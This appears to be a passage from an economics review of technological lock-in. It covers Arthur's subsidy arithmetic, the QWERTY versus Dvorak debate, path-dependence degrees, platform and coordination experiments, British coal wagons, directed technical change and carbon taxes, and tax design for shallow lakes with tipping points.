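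The government can lower the rate as B catches up, and stop paying once B is 10 ahead. The last column of the table gives the total paid, assuming the government always pays just enough to attract both types.

| A's lead | Subsidy needed to win S-types | Subsidy needed to win both types | Total paid until B leads by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | above 10 | 55 |
| 10 | above 0 | above 20 | 210 |
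| 50 | above 40 | above 60 | 1,830 |
| 500 | above 490 | above 510 | 130,305 |

A lead ten times as large costs about seventy times as much to reverse, because the government must pay more people and pay each of them more. Delay also makes a planned subsidy too small. A rate of 45 would win over the S-types at a lead of 50, but it would win over nobody if the lead reached 55 before the payments began.

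Arthur (1989) concluded that lock-in is "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". The calculation supports this for any subsidy of a fixed size, since A's lead will eventually outgrow it. But Arthur's formal property concerns arbitrarily small changes, and he wrote in his 1983 paper that a large subsidy can drive out the dominant technology. He saw this as a danger for a government that wanted to keep both road and rail healthy, because a small subsidy to the weaker one would achieve nothing and a large one would destroy the stronger.

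The cost also depends on the assumption that the technologies never stop improving. If each stopped improving after a hundred adoptions, even a lead of 500 would be worth at most 100 to an S-type, and a subsidy just above 90 would win him over. Arthur noted that the two technologies may share the market if the gains from experience run out.

Pigou's rule would make matters worse here. It would subsidize each adopter for improving his technology for later adopters. After lock-in, all later adopters choose A, so only choosing A helps them. The subsidy would therefore go to A, even in the market where B would have given higher returns in the long run.

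Arthur advised acting early. In the market with two types, a subsidy of 2 for B at the start raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and one just above 10 ensures that it wins. But at that stage the government may not know which technology deserves support. Arthur acknowledged that exploring many unknown technologies is also expensive, and cited the controversy over solar energy subsidies as an example of how hard it is to judge eventual returns.

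### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known supposed case of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, so if two bars jammed, she might type a string of repeated letters and not discover it until she raised the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873 he and his partner licensed the machine to Remington, whose mechanics finished the layout. According to David, the mechanics moved the R to the top row so that salesmen could quickly type "type writer" from that row alone.

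In the early 1880s Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rivals were selling machines without bars that jammed. Some of these had an "Ideal" keyboard, with ten letters in the home row that could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s manufacturers were settling on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed for the Remington keyboard in the late 1880s. A typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the layout she had learned. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and students learned the layout that employers had, so each group's choices made QWERTY more attractive to the other. Manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.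 Lock-in therefore resulted from both the cost of retraining and the need for coordination.

This matters mainly if a better layout than QWERTY existed, and David thought one did. August Dvorak's 1930s keyboard supposedly allowed much faster typing, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system", but warned that one case could not establish how often this happens.

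### How much faster is Dvorak?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak keyboard. An obvious weakness of the Navy study is that Dvorak conducted it, as a naval officer, and stood to profit from his patent. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, contrast it with a test of twenty typists that the US government published in 1956. The Dvorak typists made more errors, and the researcher advised against adopting the keyboard.

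Later estimates give Dvorak a modest advantage. The economic historian Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4% faster. A test of eight people typing letter pairs is weak evidence about office work, but the result is in line with the other low estimates.

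Suppose the advantage is only 4%, and that a typist types for four hours a day and would need a hundred hours to retrain. She would save about nine minutes a day, so she would need some 650 working days to recover the time. For many typists, keeping QWERTY would then be the right decision even if every office had both keyboards. People learning to type for the first time would still lose some speed by learning QWERTY, but they also have to use other people's machines, which gives them a reason to learn the common layout.

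Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY was an excellent design for its time. Some letters in Sholes's machine had to sit on neighbouring typebars, and he chose pairs that rarely occur together in English. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, would have moved neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY was not an accident. It weakens David's account less, because David knew that Sholes had arranged the keys to prevent jams and was asking why the arrangement outlasted the machine.

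Galbraith and Kay reply that later typewriters could jam too, and that QWERTY makes the typist alternate hands often, which is fast, though they tested alternation on only ten pairs and five triples of letters. A stronger point is that computer users can now rearrange their keyboards with software. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, many people who type all day on their own computers should have switched. David had mentioned an early Apple computer with a built-in Dvorak switch and expected few people to use it. The small number who have switched suggests that the cost of relearning is now a larger obstacle than the lack of suitable machines.

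### Was a better choice known and feasible?

The keyboard dispute led to a wider one about what counts as a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* divides path dependence into three degrees, by whether it causes a loss and whether anyone could have avoided that loss.

First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but causes no loss. Some old clocks, including one in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. Clockmakers could have settled on either direction, and nobody is worse off with the present one. In the second degree, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third degree, people passed over a better alternative that was both known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis call this kind of loss remediable and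 argue that only a remediable loss is a market failure.

They doubt that this happens often, because a person who knows that a better technology exists can usually profit from that knowledge. Suppose that someone owns B in Arthur's second example and can charge people to use it. The first adopter would get 6 more from A, so the owner pays him slightly more than 6 to choose B, then pays the next adopter slightly less, and so on. After twenty adoptions, B is as attractive as A and the owner has spent about 63. She could then collect up to about 950 in fees from the next eighty adopters, because B is worth that much more to them than an undeveloped A. Even if ninety people had already chosen A, she could win the market for B by subsidising fifty adoptions at a total cost of about 380.

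Liebowitz and Margolis make the same argument about a landowner who attracts the first firms to a new town with low rents and recovers the money from those who come later. Their main historical example is the videocassette recorder. Sony's Betamax faced almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but RCA's machines in the rival VHS format outsold it within months of their launch in 1977. VHS used a larger cassette that could record a whole film or football game, which many buyers valued more than a compact cassette.

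Arthur assumes there are no such owners, so the objection limits where his model applies but does not refute it. Nobody could charge for using a railway gauge or a typing habit. Even where an owner exists, it must be able to raise the money and be right about which technology will improve faster.

David's defenders replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had set the wrong test. Puffert argues that most of the interesting cases are of the second degree, because people usually commit themselves to a new technology before anyone knows what it will become. David had written that lock-in may happen too quickly for people to learn the payoffs. Foreseeable mistakes are indeed rare under those conditions, but the loss can still be large, and nobody could have predicted the result from tastes and costs alone. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never examined David's claim that independent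 teachers had made QWERTY dominant. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any manufacturers did.

Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, reviewed a later defence of David's account by Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl and judged that it mostly misrepresented David's critics.

Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of coordinating a switch like any other cost, so if it exceeds the gain from switching, keeping the existing technology is efficient. This is sensible advice for a government that would face the same cost. But the cost of coordination depends partly on laws and ownership, which a government can change. If existing institutions are treated as fixed, a large loss can be classified as efficient merely because those institutions make it costly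 to remove.

For a corrective tax, the second and third degrees differ mainly in timing. In the second degree, the government could have prevented the loss cheaply at the start but did not know that it should. By the time it knows, escape costs much more, and it may be right to leave things as they are.

### Choosing platforms in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid the argument about what people knew, because the experimenter decides which option is better and tells everyone. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, recruited 80 participants and put them in markets of four, with two players of one kind and two of another, like buyers and sellers. In every period, each player paid a fee to join one of two platforms and earned more if players of the other kind joined it too. Each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was open for the first five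 periods, and players could choose freely for the remaining ten.

*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), which reports a later repeat of the experiment, lists the payoffs. In one version, each player earned 9 per period after the fee if all four were on the better platform, and 7 if all four were on the worse one. A player who switched alone earned 1. Both arrangements were therefore equilibria, and a group that had spent five periods on the worse platform had some reason to stay there.

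None of the sixty markets got stuck on the inferior platform, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). When the better platform charged a higher fee, its share grew more slowly but still reached 90% after four periods, according to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck lay more in the minds of theorists than in real markets. *Competing Matchmakers*, a follow-up by Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

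Heggedal and Helland obtained the same result with the original payoffs, using students at a Norwegian business school. They then raised one payoff, before the fee, from 13 to 24. A player received it when he was on the worse platform with both players of the other kind but without the other player of his own kind. This arrangement was not an equilibrium, because the other player of his kind, alone on the better platform, would gain by joining him. The equilibria were the same as before, and the better platform still paid more if everyone used it. Yet its share stayed below 30% throughout the last ten periods, compared with more than 80% after the eighth period under the original payoffs.

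These failures were not lock-in either, since the players did not settle on the worse platform. In the final round of markets, 27% of them changed their choice from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland think players kept returning to whatever had recently paid them well. They also found that giving the worse platform a head start lowered the chance that a player chose the better one by about 10 percentage points.

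The experiments are good evidence that a few well-informed people can leave a bad equilibrium when moving is easy, but much weaker evidence about Arthur's or David's kind of lock-in. The players had no old skills to lose, and earlier use did not improve a platform. The markets were also tiny. As in Sandholm's model, a group of four may escape through a couple of lucky moves, but the equivalent luck would be almost impossible in a population of thousands.

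### Britain's coal wagons

The British coal wagon is a better historical candidate for lock-in than the keyboard. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked Britain's "silly little bobtailed carriages", which were much smaller than American or German ones. Stations, tracks and loading equipment suited the small wagons. Collieries owned most of the wagons and the railways pulled them, an arrangement that had benefited both in the mid-nineteenth century.

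Puffert reports estimates by the historian Peter Scott that modern, larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, with a return to society of about 24% a year. The law discouraged this change by requiring the railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, so no one gained much by starting. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the collieries after the Second World War.

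Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they let coal users receive small deliveries by rail, which saved them the cost of carting coal by road. Scott found that few users benefited this way. Van Vleck's estimate of the possible savings was also lower, mainly because she assumed that ownership and regulation would not change.

A marginal tax would have had the same difficulty here as in Sturm's two-household economy. Replacing one small wagon would have saved almost nothing while the rest remained, so a tax equal to that saving would have been close to zero. Nationalisation put the wagons, the track and the mines under public control, so they could be replaced together.

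The case seems to meet the test of a known and feasible improvement. Veblen had pointed out the problem thirty years before anyone solved it, and the return on investment was high. Puffert still hesitates to call it third-degree path dependence, because Scott did not work out the cost of changing the law and the ownership earlier. The gain looks large enough to cover a substantial cost, but the classification also depends on whether an earlier government could have changed the rules without nationalising two industries.

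### How often has anyone shown harmful lock-in?

Mere persistence is far easier to find. More than half of the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway of that width. Most engineers have preferred a broader gauge, but Puffert reports that they do not think the gain in efficiency is worth the cost of conversion. Differences in gauge between neighboring railways have done more harm. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and changing it would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars. Puffert attributes these losses mainly to builders who could not foresee that local lines would form international networks. North American railways, by contrast, agreed on a common gauge soon after long-distance traffic grew.

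In other cases nobody can be sure that the losing technology was better. Robin Cowan argues that most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors because engineers had already developed them for submarines and governments wanted civilian reactors quickly during the Cold War. He gives scientific reasons to think that other designs might have been better with as much development, but they never received it, so the comparison rests on engineering judgment.

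Cowan and Philip Gunby found a clearer obstacle in farming. Some farmers could control pests with predatory insects, but chemicals drifting from neighbouring fields kill those insects. A farmer therefore cannot easily change methods unless his neighbours do, and the difficulty of persuading them all often prevents the change. This lock-in is local, and new pests or resistance to pesticides have sometimes ended it.

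Of these cases, only the coal wagons have a measured loss, a known remedy and a long delay in applying it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the lack of proven cases a strong reason to doubt that harmful lock-in is common. This inference is reasonable for products with owners who can advertise, cut prices and train users. It is less convincing for technologies that never received enough investment to show what they could do, because the evidence their test requires would exist only if someone had developed those technologies. Harmful lock-in is possible and occasionally well documented, but the survival of an old technology is weak evidence of it. In most cases historians have studied closely, people kept the old technology because switching would have cost more than it was worth, or because no one knew in time that something else would be better.

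## Whether a temporary tax can end lock-in

Arthur's calculations suggest that lock-in is expensive to escape, but even in his market the government could stop paying once the other technology was far enough ahead. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) makes the strongest case for such temporary measures. In its model, a temporary policy can permanently turn research away from polluting technology.

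### Clean and dirty research

The model economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy, and workers use machines to produce both. Every scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines in each period (five years in the numerical version). If she succeeds, she improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for one period. Economists call this directed technical change, because profit determines which technologies scientists improve.

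The same percentage improvement adds more to a machine that is already good. The more advanced sector also tends to employ more workers, who need more machines. Against this, the backward sector's output is scarcer and sells at a higher price, but this advantage is too small to compensate if the two inputs can easily replace each other. When research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

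(*C*/*D*)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where *C* and *D* are the average productivity of clean and dirty machines, and α, the share of income spent on machines, is about one third. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At an elasticity of 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input raises the use of the clean input, relative to the dirty one, by 3%. Whenever ε is above 1, the more advanced sector attracts the scientists.

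Dirty production reduces the quality of the environment, which recovers by a fixed proportion each period, up to a natural maximum. If quality falls to zero, it stays there, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an environmental disaster. Fossil technology starts out ahead, so without a policy all scientists work on it and its lead keeps growing. Dirty production then grows without limit, which eventually causes a disaster. But if the dirty input depends on a scarce resource such as oil, its rising price may move scientists to clean technology in time to prevent this.

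### Why the policy can end

Suppose the elasticity is 3 and clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. The exponent is then 4/3, so clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. A subsidy of slightly more than 150% of the profits from clean research would make up the difference and move every scientist into the clean sector. Clean technology would then improve by 2% a year, the rate in the paper's numerical example, while dirty technology would not improve. The productivity gap would close in about 35 years, and the subsidy could shrink towards zero as the gap narrowed. After that, clean research would be more profitable without a subsidy, and the feedback that had caused the lock-in would keep scientists in the clean sector.

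Whether pollution then falls depends on the elasticity. As clean machines improve, workers move into the clean sector, but the dirty input also becomes more expensive relative to the clean one, which encourages people to produce it. The first effect is stronger if the elasticity is above 1.5. At an elasticity of 3, dirty production eventually falls by about 2% a year, and a temporary policy prevents the disaster as long as the environment is healthy enough to survive the transition.

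At an elasticity of 1.25, dirty production would keep growing by about 0.3% a year even after everyone stopped improving dirty machines. Even this slow growth ends in disaster, so the government would have to intervene permanently. If the elasticity is below 1, the economy needs more of both inputs to grow, so it can avoid disaster only if it stops growing.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a high elasticity realistic, because renewable energy can do the same work as fossil energy once people can store and transport it efficiently. They did not estimate the elasticity, but ran their numerical example with values of 3 and 10. At 10, clean inputs make up 90% of the total within 30 years, but at 3 this takes more than a century, even if all research switches to clean technology immediately. If the government also gives less weight to future generations, the best carbon tax rises for more than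 185 years before it starts to fall, so a "temporary" tax can last longer than most governments or constitutions have.

### Why the best policy has two parts

A carbon tax can redirect research without a subsidy. In the example where clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, a tax of about 36% on the dirty input would make clean research as profitable as dirty research, because buyers would shift to the clean input and enlarge the market for clean machines.

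But the tax needed to move scientists into clean research can be far higher than the one that best reduces current pollution. With an elasticity of 10 and the higher of two discount rates, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the initial carbon tax had to be 40 times as high without a research subsidy as with one. Such a tax heavily cuts production and consumption in the early years, while a subsidy redirects research directly. The best policy therefore taxes dirty production for the harm it does and subsidizes clean research because later inventors build on it without paying.

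The government in the model works out the best path for the whole future and sets the subsidy to match, so the policy succeeds partly because the government already knows where it wants the economy to go. A regulator who set the subsidy by measuring how much scientists currently help one another would reward dirty research, because at the start all the scientists work on dirty machines. In Arthur's market, the same rule would reward the leading technology.

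Economists have also disputed how important the subsidy is. Nowzohour (2021), in *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?*, reports that Greaker and Heggedal found the subsidy less important when inventors hold permanent patents. An inventor who will earn profits for decades cares about future carbon taxes, so a tax she expects to last can attract her to clean research today. Acemoglu and colleagues had pointed out that even a permanent patent does not pay an inventor for later inventions that build on hers. A further paper by Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl strengthened the case for subsidies again by allowing better inventions to replace patented ones.

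### What delay costs

Delay lets dirty technology pull further ahead. In the example above, ten more years of dirty research would raise the initial subsidy from about 150% to about 230% of profits, and the time needed to close the gap from 35 years to 45. The economy also grows more slowly while clean technology catches up. At first, clean research would take about two and a half years to raise output as much as dirty research would in one year, and this would rise to more than three years after the ten-year delay.

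Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated the total loss, including environmental damage, as the permanent percentage cut in consumption that would be equally bad. The result depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which the government reduces the weight it gives to people's welfare for each year further into the future. The economist Nicholas Stern had used 0.1% and William Nordhaus 1.5%.

| Elasticity | Discount rate | Loss from 10 years' delay | Loss from 20 years' delay | Loss from 30 years' delay | Loss from using a carbon tax without a research subsidy |
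|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.50% | 13.37% | 16.49% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 0.79% | 1.66% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.30% | 3.88% | 5.52% | 1.92% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 3.15% |

Delay does the most harm when the inputs are close substitutes, because society soon abandons the dirty machines that scientists spent the extra years improving. It does almost no harm in the last row, because even under the best policy, research doesn't move into the clean sector for about 50 years. In that case, temperature rises for about 300 years and comes close to the 6°C that counts as a disaster in the example.

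According to the paper, omitting the subsidy typically causes a smaller loss than delay. This is true at the lower discount rate, but at the higher one even a thirty-year delay causes a smaller loss than relying on the tax alone. The argument for acting immediately is therefore weaker than the argument for redirecting research at some point, because it depends much more on how a government values the distant future.

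### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) looked for the same feedback in the car industry, using patents filed by 3,412 firms and individuals at 80 patent offices between 1965 and 2005. They classified patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they used only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

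Aghion and colleagues used fuel prices, including tax, as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Oil costs much the same everywhere, and most of the differences between countries in how fuel prices changed come from taxes. Because car makers depend on different markets, each firm was given its own fuel price, weighted by where it had sought patents before 1986. If a firm had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices counted for two thirds of the total, before a further adjustment for the size of each economy.

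From 1986 to 2005, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones the following year. When Aghion and colleagues used fuel taxes instead of prices, the figures fell to about 4% and 2%. Electricity prices had the opposite effect, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect growing public concern about the climate. The estimates vary with the statistical method, and one older method gave no clear effect on clean patents and an implausibly large effect on dirty ones.

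Firms also tended to keep filing the kind of patents they already held. A firm with a 10% larger stock of past dirty patents filed about 5.6% more new dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. A firm with a 10% larger stock of clean patents filed about 3% more clean patents, with no clear change in dirty ones. Firms also filed more clean patents when their researchers worked in countries where other companies did more clean research.

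Aghion and colleagues then simulated when the stock of clean patents would overtake the stock of dirty ones. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, this happened well after 2030, and with a permanent price rise of 10% it still happened after 2030. A permanent rise of 40% brought the date forward to 2020, or to 2022 if the higher price also slowed economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year.

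The same 40% price rise had much less effect when the simulation excluded the influence of past patents. The feedback that keeps firms working on combustion engines can therefore also increase the effect of a tax, as the 2012 model predicted. But the simulated price rise was permanent, so the study is more direct evidence that a tax can redirect research than that the tax can later end.

The patent data provide little support for research subsidies. Government spending on clean transport research had no clear effect on clean patents, though it was associated with more patents for fuel-efficient combustion engines. Aghion and colleagues say this is because most of the money was for energy efficiency. If they are right, the result mainly shows that a subsidy has to go to the technology the government wants to become dominant.

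### The cost of moving researchers

In the 2012 model, a scientist who has spent her career on combustion engines can switch to batteries with no loss of ability. Nowzohour instead assumed that a scientist who has just entered the clean sector is less likely to succeed, and that her chances fall further if many others move at the same time. This could represent the years it takes to learn a new field or the difficulty new firms have raising money. Under these assumptions, the best policy moves scientists into clean research over about 15 years instead of five. The tax and subsidy need to be considerably higher at the start, but they don't need to last much longer overall.

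Nowzohour also considered a government that overlooks these costs. Its subsidy would be just enough to move scientists if moving were free, so they stay where they are. Dirty technology pulls further ahead, the planned policy becomes even less adequate in the next period, and the economy ends in disaster even though people have paid a carbon tax all along. Because a policy that is slightly too weak can fail completely, Nowzohour recommends that a government in doubt choose the stricter policy.

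The failure is complete only if the government keeps to its original plan. If it noticed after five years that no researchers had moved, it could raise the subsidy. It would then face a wider gap and a more polluted environment, but in most cases it could still succeed. Governments therefore have a good reason to track where researchers go, because they can observe this much sooner than a fall in pollution.

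### A higher bonus for a group that is stuck

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper 2006) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing a temporary payment. Its participants faced a coordination failure. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts 2009) describes the design. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played the employees of four-worker firms. In every round, each employee chose how many hours of a forty-hour week to work hard, in steps of ten. The fewest hours chosen by any employee determined the firm's output, just as the slowest worker sets the pace of an assembly line.

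An employee received 200 units of play money, minus 5 for each hour of his own effort, plus a bonus for each hour worked by the employee who worked least. If everyone chose zero hours, the bonus paid nothing, however large it was, so nobody could gain by being the only one to work more. The subsidy likewise paid nothing in Sturm's traditional economy. Brandts and Cooper set the bonus at 6 for the first ten rounds so that most firms would get stuck at zero. *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper 2005) reports a later experiment in which groups always slipped into coordination failure if no manager intervened.

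With a bonus of 6, an employee who raised his effort from zero to ten hours gained 10 if all three colleagues did the same and lost 50 otherwise. If he thought they would decide independently, the increase was worthwhile only if he believed each had at least a 94% chance of joining him. At a bonus of 14, the potential gain rose to 90 and the required chance fell to 71%. (Brandts gives this figure as 76%, but the payoffs imply 71%.) The higher bonus left the bad equilibrium in place but made trying to leave it less risky.

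After ten rounds the bonus rose in every firm, reaching 14 in some and rising by less in others. For the last ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper lowered it in some of the firms where it had reached 14. They found that a higher bonus improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once employees had reached a higher level of effort, cutting the bonus made little difference.

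The four employees rarely all responded to the higher bonus at once. But each could see how hard the others had worked, so those who were slower to respond could tell that others were trying even while output remained low. This may have helped firms escape low output gradually, but people in a large economy usually know much less about one another.

Lowering the bonus again, from 14 to 6, raised the firm's earnings from 260 to 1,540 per round if all four employees kept working forty hours. But the firm could not safely remove the bonus, because at any rate below 5 each employee would gain by working less, whatever his colleagues did. Ten rounds are also too few to tell whether the higher effort would have lasted. The experiment is still good evidence that leaving a bad equilibrium can require a larger payment than staying out of it.

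### When a temporary push is enough

A temporary policy can work only if an alternative can replace the old technology. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered inventions that make existing machines less polluting, such as filters. Subsidies for these have to be permanent because the polluting machines remain in use. The alternative must also be productive enough for research to build on. In the model, research improves each technology by a percentage of its current productivity, so a technology that did not work at all would never improve, however high the tax on its rival.

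A temporary tax or subsidy must also be large enough and last long enough to end lock-in. In the factory town, a tax at half the correct rate removed three quarters of the loss, but in the research model, a subsidy slightly below the required level might not move any scientists to clean research. If the subsidy were high enough but ended after 30 of the necessary 35 years, dirty machines would still be about 10% more productive than clean ones, so scientists would go back to working on them and the lock-in would continue.

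In some settings the best policy is permanent. Nowzohour cites one such case, a version of the model by Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer in which technologies improve through use, as they do in Arthur's market. Lock-in would not necessarily return if the policy ended. Each user's experience still helps later users after the better technology has become dominant, so a subsidy may remain worthwhile for that reason alone.

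The longer a decision commits people, the more they have to trust the government. A scientist whose patent lasts five years can respond to a subsidy that is already in force. The employees in Brandts and Cooper's experiment knew that the bonus would stay the same for ten rounds and had to guess only what their colleagues would do. A company that builds a battery factory has to judge what fuel will cost for decades. If it expects the next government to abolish the tax, it may not build. A promise to keep the tax until clean technology has caught up would reassure the company more than a fixed end date, which might come just before the factory could compete.

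Starting early reduces the size and length of the push, and therefore how much people have to believe. But the government in the 2012 model, unlike Arthur's, knows from the beginning which technology it wants to support. A real government that waits to find out may still be able to redirect research later, but it will need a larger and longer push. In the model, once environmental quality reaches zero, it stays there however clean the machines become, so redirecting research no longer helps.

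## Tipping points and harms that do not reverse

In the model of clean and dirty research, the environment recovers steadily until it fails altogether. Shallow lakes are more complicated. Fertiliser and waste water may wash into a lake for years with little visible effect, until the water turns from clear to green and murky. The phosphorus they carry feeds algae, which block the light, so the plants on the lake bed die and the water fleas that graze on algae disappear with them. Returning the inflow to its level just before the change does not bring the clear water back. This is hysteresis, where a change reverses only after its cause is cut well below the level that triggered it.

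### Three kinds of lake

Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe the lake with one equation. If *x* is the amount of phosphorus in the algae and *a* is the inflow, *x* changes at the rate

*a* − *bx* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

The lake loses *bx* as phosphorus sinks, flows out or ends up in other living things. The last term is phosphorus that the lake releases back into its own water. This release is tiny when *x* is small, then rises steeply, and finally levels off at 1. (A fuller version, in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025), tracks the phosphorus in the mud separately.)

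At its steepest, the release rises by about 0.65 for each extra unit of *x*. If *b* is larger than that, extra phosphorus always increases the losses by more than the release, so the lake changes gradually in both directions. If *b* is smaller, then over some range of *x* extra phosphorus increases the release by more than the losses, which leads to further increases in phosphorus.

| *b* | The lake turns murky when inflow rises above | It clears when inflow falls below |
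|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no sudden change | no sudden change |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.48 | 0.062 | never |

When *b* is 0.52, phosphorus jumps from 0.31 to 1.44 at the tipping point, and inflow must then fall by almost three quarters before the lake clears. When *b* is 0.5, the lake clears only if inflow falls to zero. When *b* is 0.48, phosphorus stays at 1.33 even if none flows in, because the lake's own release replaces everything it loses. A tax can only reduce the inflow, so no tax would clear this lake. Mäler and colleagues also mention changing *b* itself, for example by releasing a certain type of fish.

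### Nearly the same tax for a clear lake and a murky one

Suppose, as Mäler and colleagues do, that an inflow of *a* is worth ln *a* to farmers and that a phosphorus level of *x* does harm of *x*². Farmers who pay a tax of *T* per unit of inflow keep adding phosphorus until one more unit is worth *T* to them, which happens at an inflow of 1/*T*. When *b* is 0.52, a tax equal to the long-run harm from one more unit of inflow can settle at either of two levels.

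| | Clear lake | Murky lake |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Inflow | 0.073 | 0.075 |
| Phosphorus | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| Benefit minus harm, per period | −2.70 | −4.68 |

The two taxes are almost equal, but the murky lake leaves people worse off than the clear one by about 2 per period. The murky lake's regulator sees no reason to change the rate. Even if she adopted the clear lake's tax, her lake would stay murky, because inflow would be 0.073, far above the 0.020 it must fall below for the lake to clear.

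To clear the lake she needs a tax above 51, nearly four times the best long-run rate, but only at first. As phosphorus falls, the lake can take more inflow and still improve. Once *x* is down to 0.6, for example, any tax above about 21 is enough. When the lake is clear, she can return to the long-run rate of 13.7. A tax that varies with the lake's state can therefore succeed where a constant one fails, provided that *b* is above 0.5.

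If she held the tax at 100, the lake would take about 50 periods to clear. People would be worse off by about 0.8 per period until then and better off by about 2 per period afterwards. A government that gives little weight to the distant future might reasonably leave the lake murky. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* similarly concludes that a policy that risks collapse can maximise welfare if collapse is unlikely enough or the planner is short-sighted enough.

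Mäler and colleagues were mainly interested in lakes that several communities share, where each community counts only its own share of the harm. With two communities and *b* at 0.6, there are two equilibria, one clear and one murky. Compared with the best joint plan, each community is worse off by less than 0.01 per period in the clear equilibrium and by about 1.4 in the murky one. Nearly all of the possible loss therefore comes from ending up in the murky equilibrium rather than from ordinary free-riding.

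When two communities share a lake, a constant tax at the best long-run rate returns it to its clear state from either equilibrium. With a hundred communities, such a tax can leave a second, murky equilibrium, and the lake may end up there if it starts with too much phosphorus. A tax that keeps adjusting would lead any number of communities along the best path. *On the optimal taxation of common-pool resources* studies how to design such taxes. Mäler and colleagues thought continual changes would be very difficult to carry out, but Singapore already revises its road charges every quarter. Predicting how the lake will respond to inflows it has not yet received is harder than adjusting the tax.

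### Why observed harm is a poor guide

As the inflow approaches the tipping point, the long-run harm from one more unit rises, but that harm also takes longer to appear. Both effects come from the same quantity, *b* − 2*x*/(1 + *x*²)², which measures how strongly the lake counteracts a small increase in phosphorus. As this quantity shrinks, the lake's eventual response and the time it takes grow in the same proportion. The last column below gives the time the lake takes to complete about two thirds of its response.

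| Inflow (*b* = 0.52) | Long-run harm per extra unit of inflow | Periods until most of the response is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 0.070 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.073 | 16 | 28 |

A regulator who bases the tax on this year's water will therefore set it too low, and her error will be largest just before the lake tips. Measuring patiently would not solve the problem either. At an inflow of 0.073, the last line of the table implies that another 0.001 would do harm of about 0.016, but it tips the lake and does harm of about 2, more than a hundred times as much.

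If she knows roughly where the tipping point is, she can protect the lake at little cost. The best tax, 13.7, keeps inflow only about 1% below the tipping point. A tax of 15 would cost farmers about 0.09 per period, but cleaner water would offset nearly 0.04 of that, leaving a net loss of about 0.05. With a tax of 13.4, people would eventually lose about 2. She should therefore choose a rate that looks too high by the ordinary rule.

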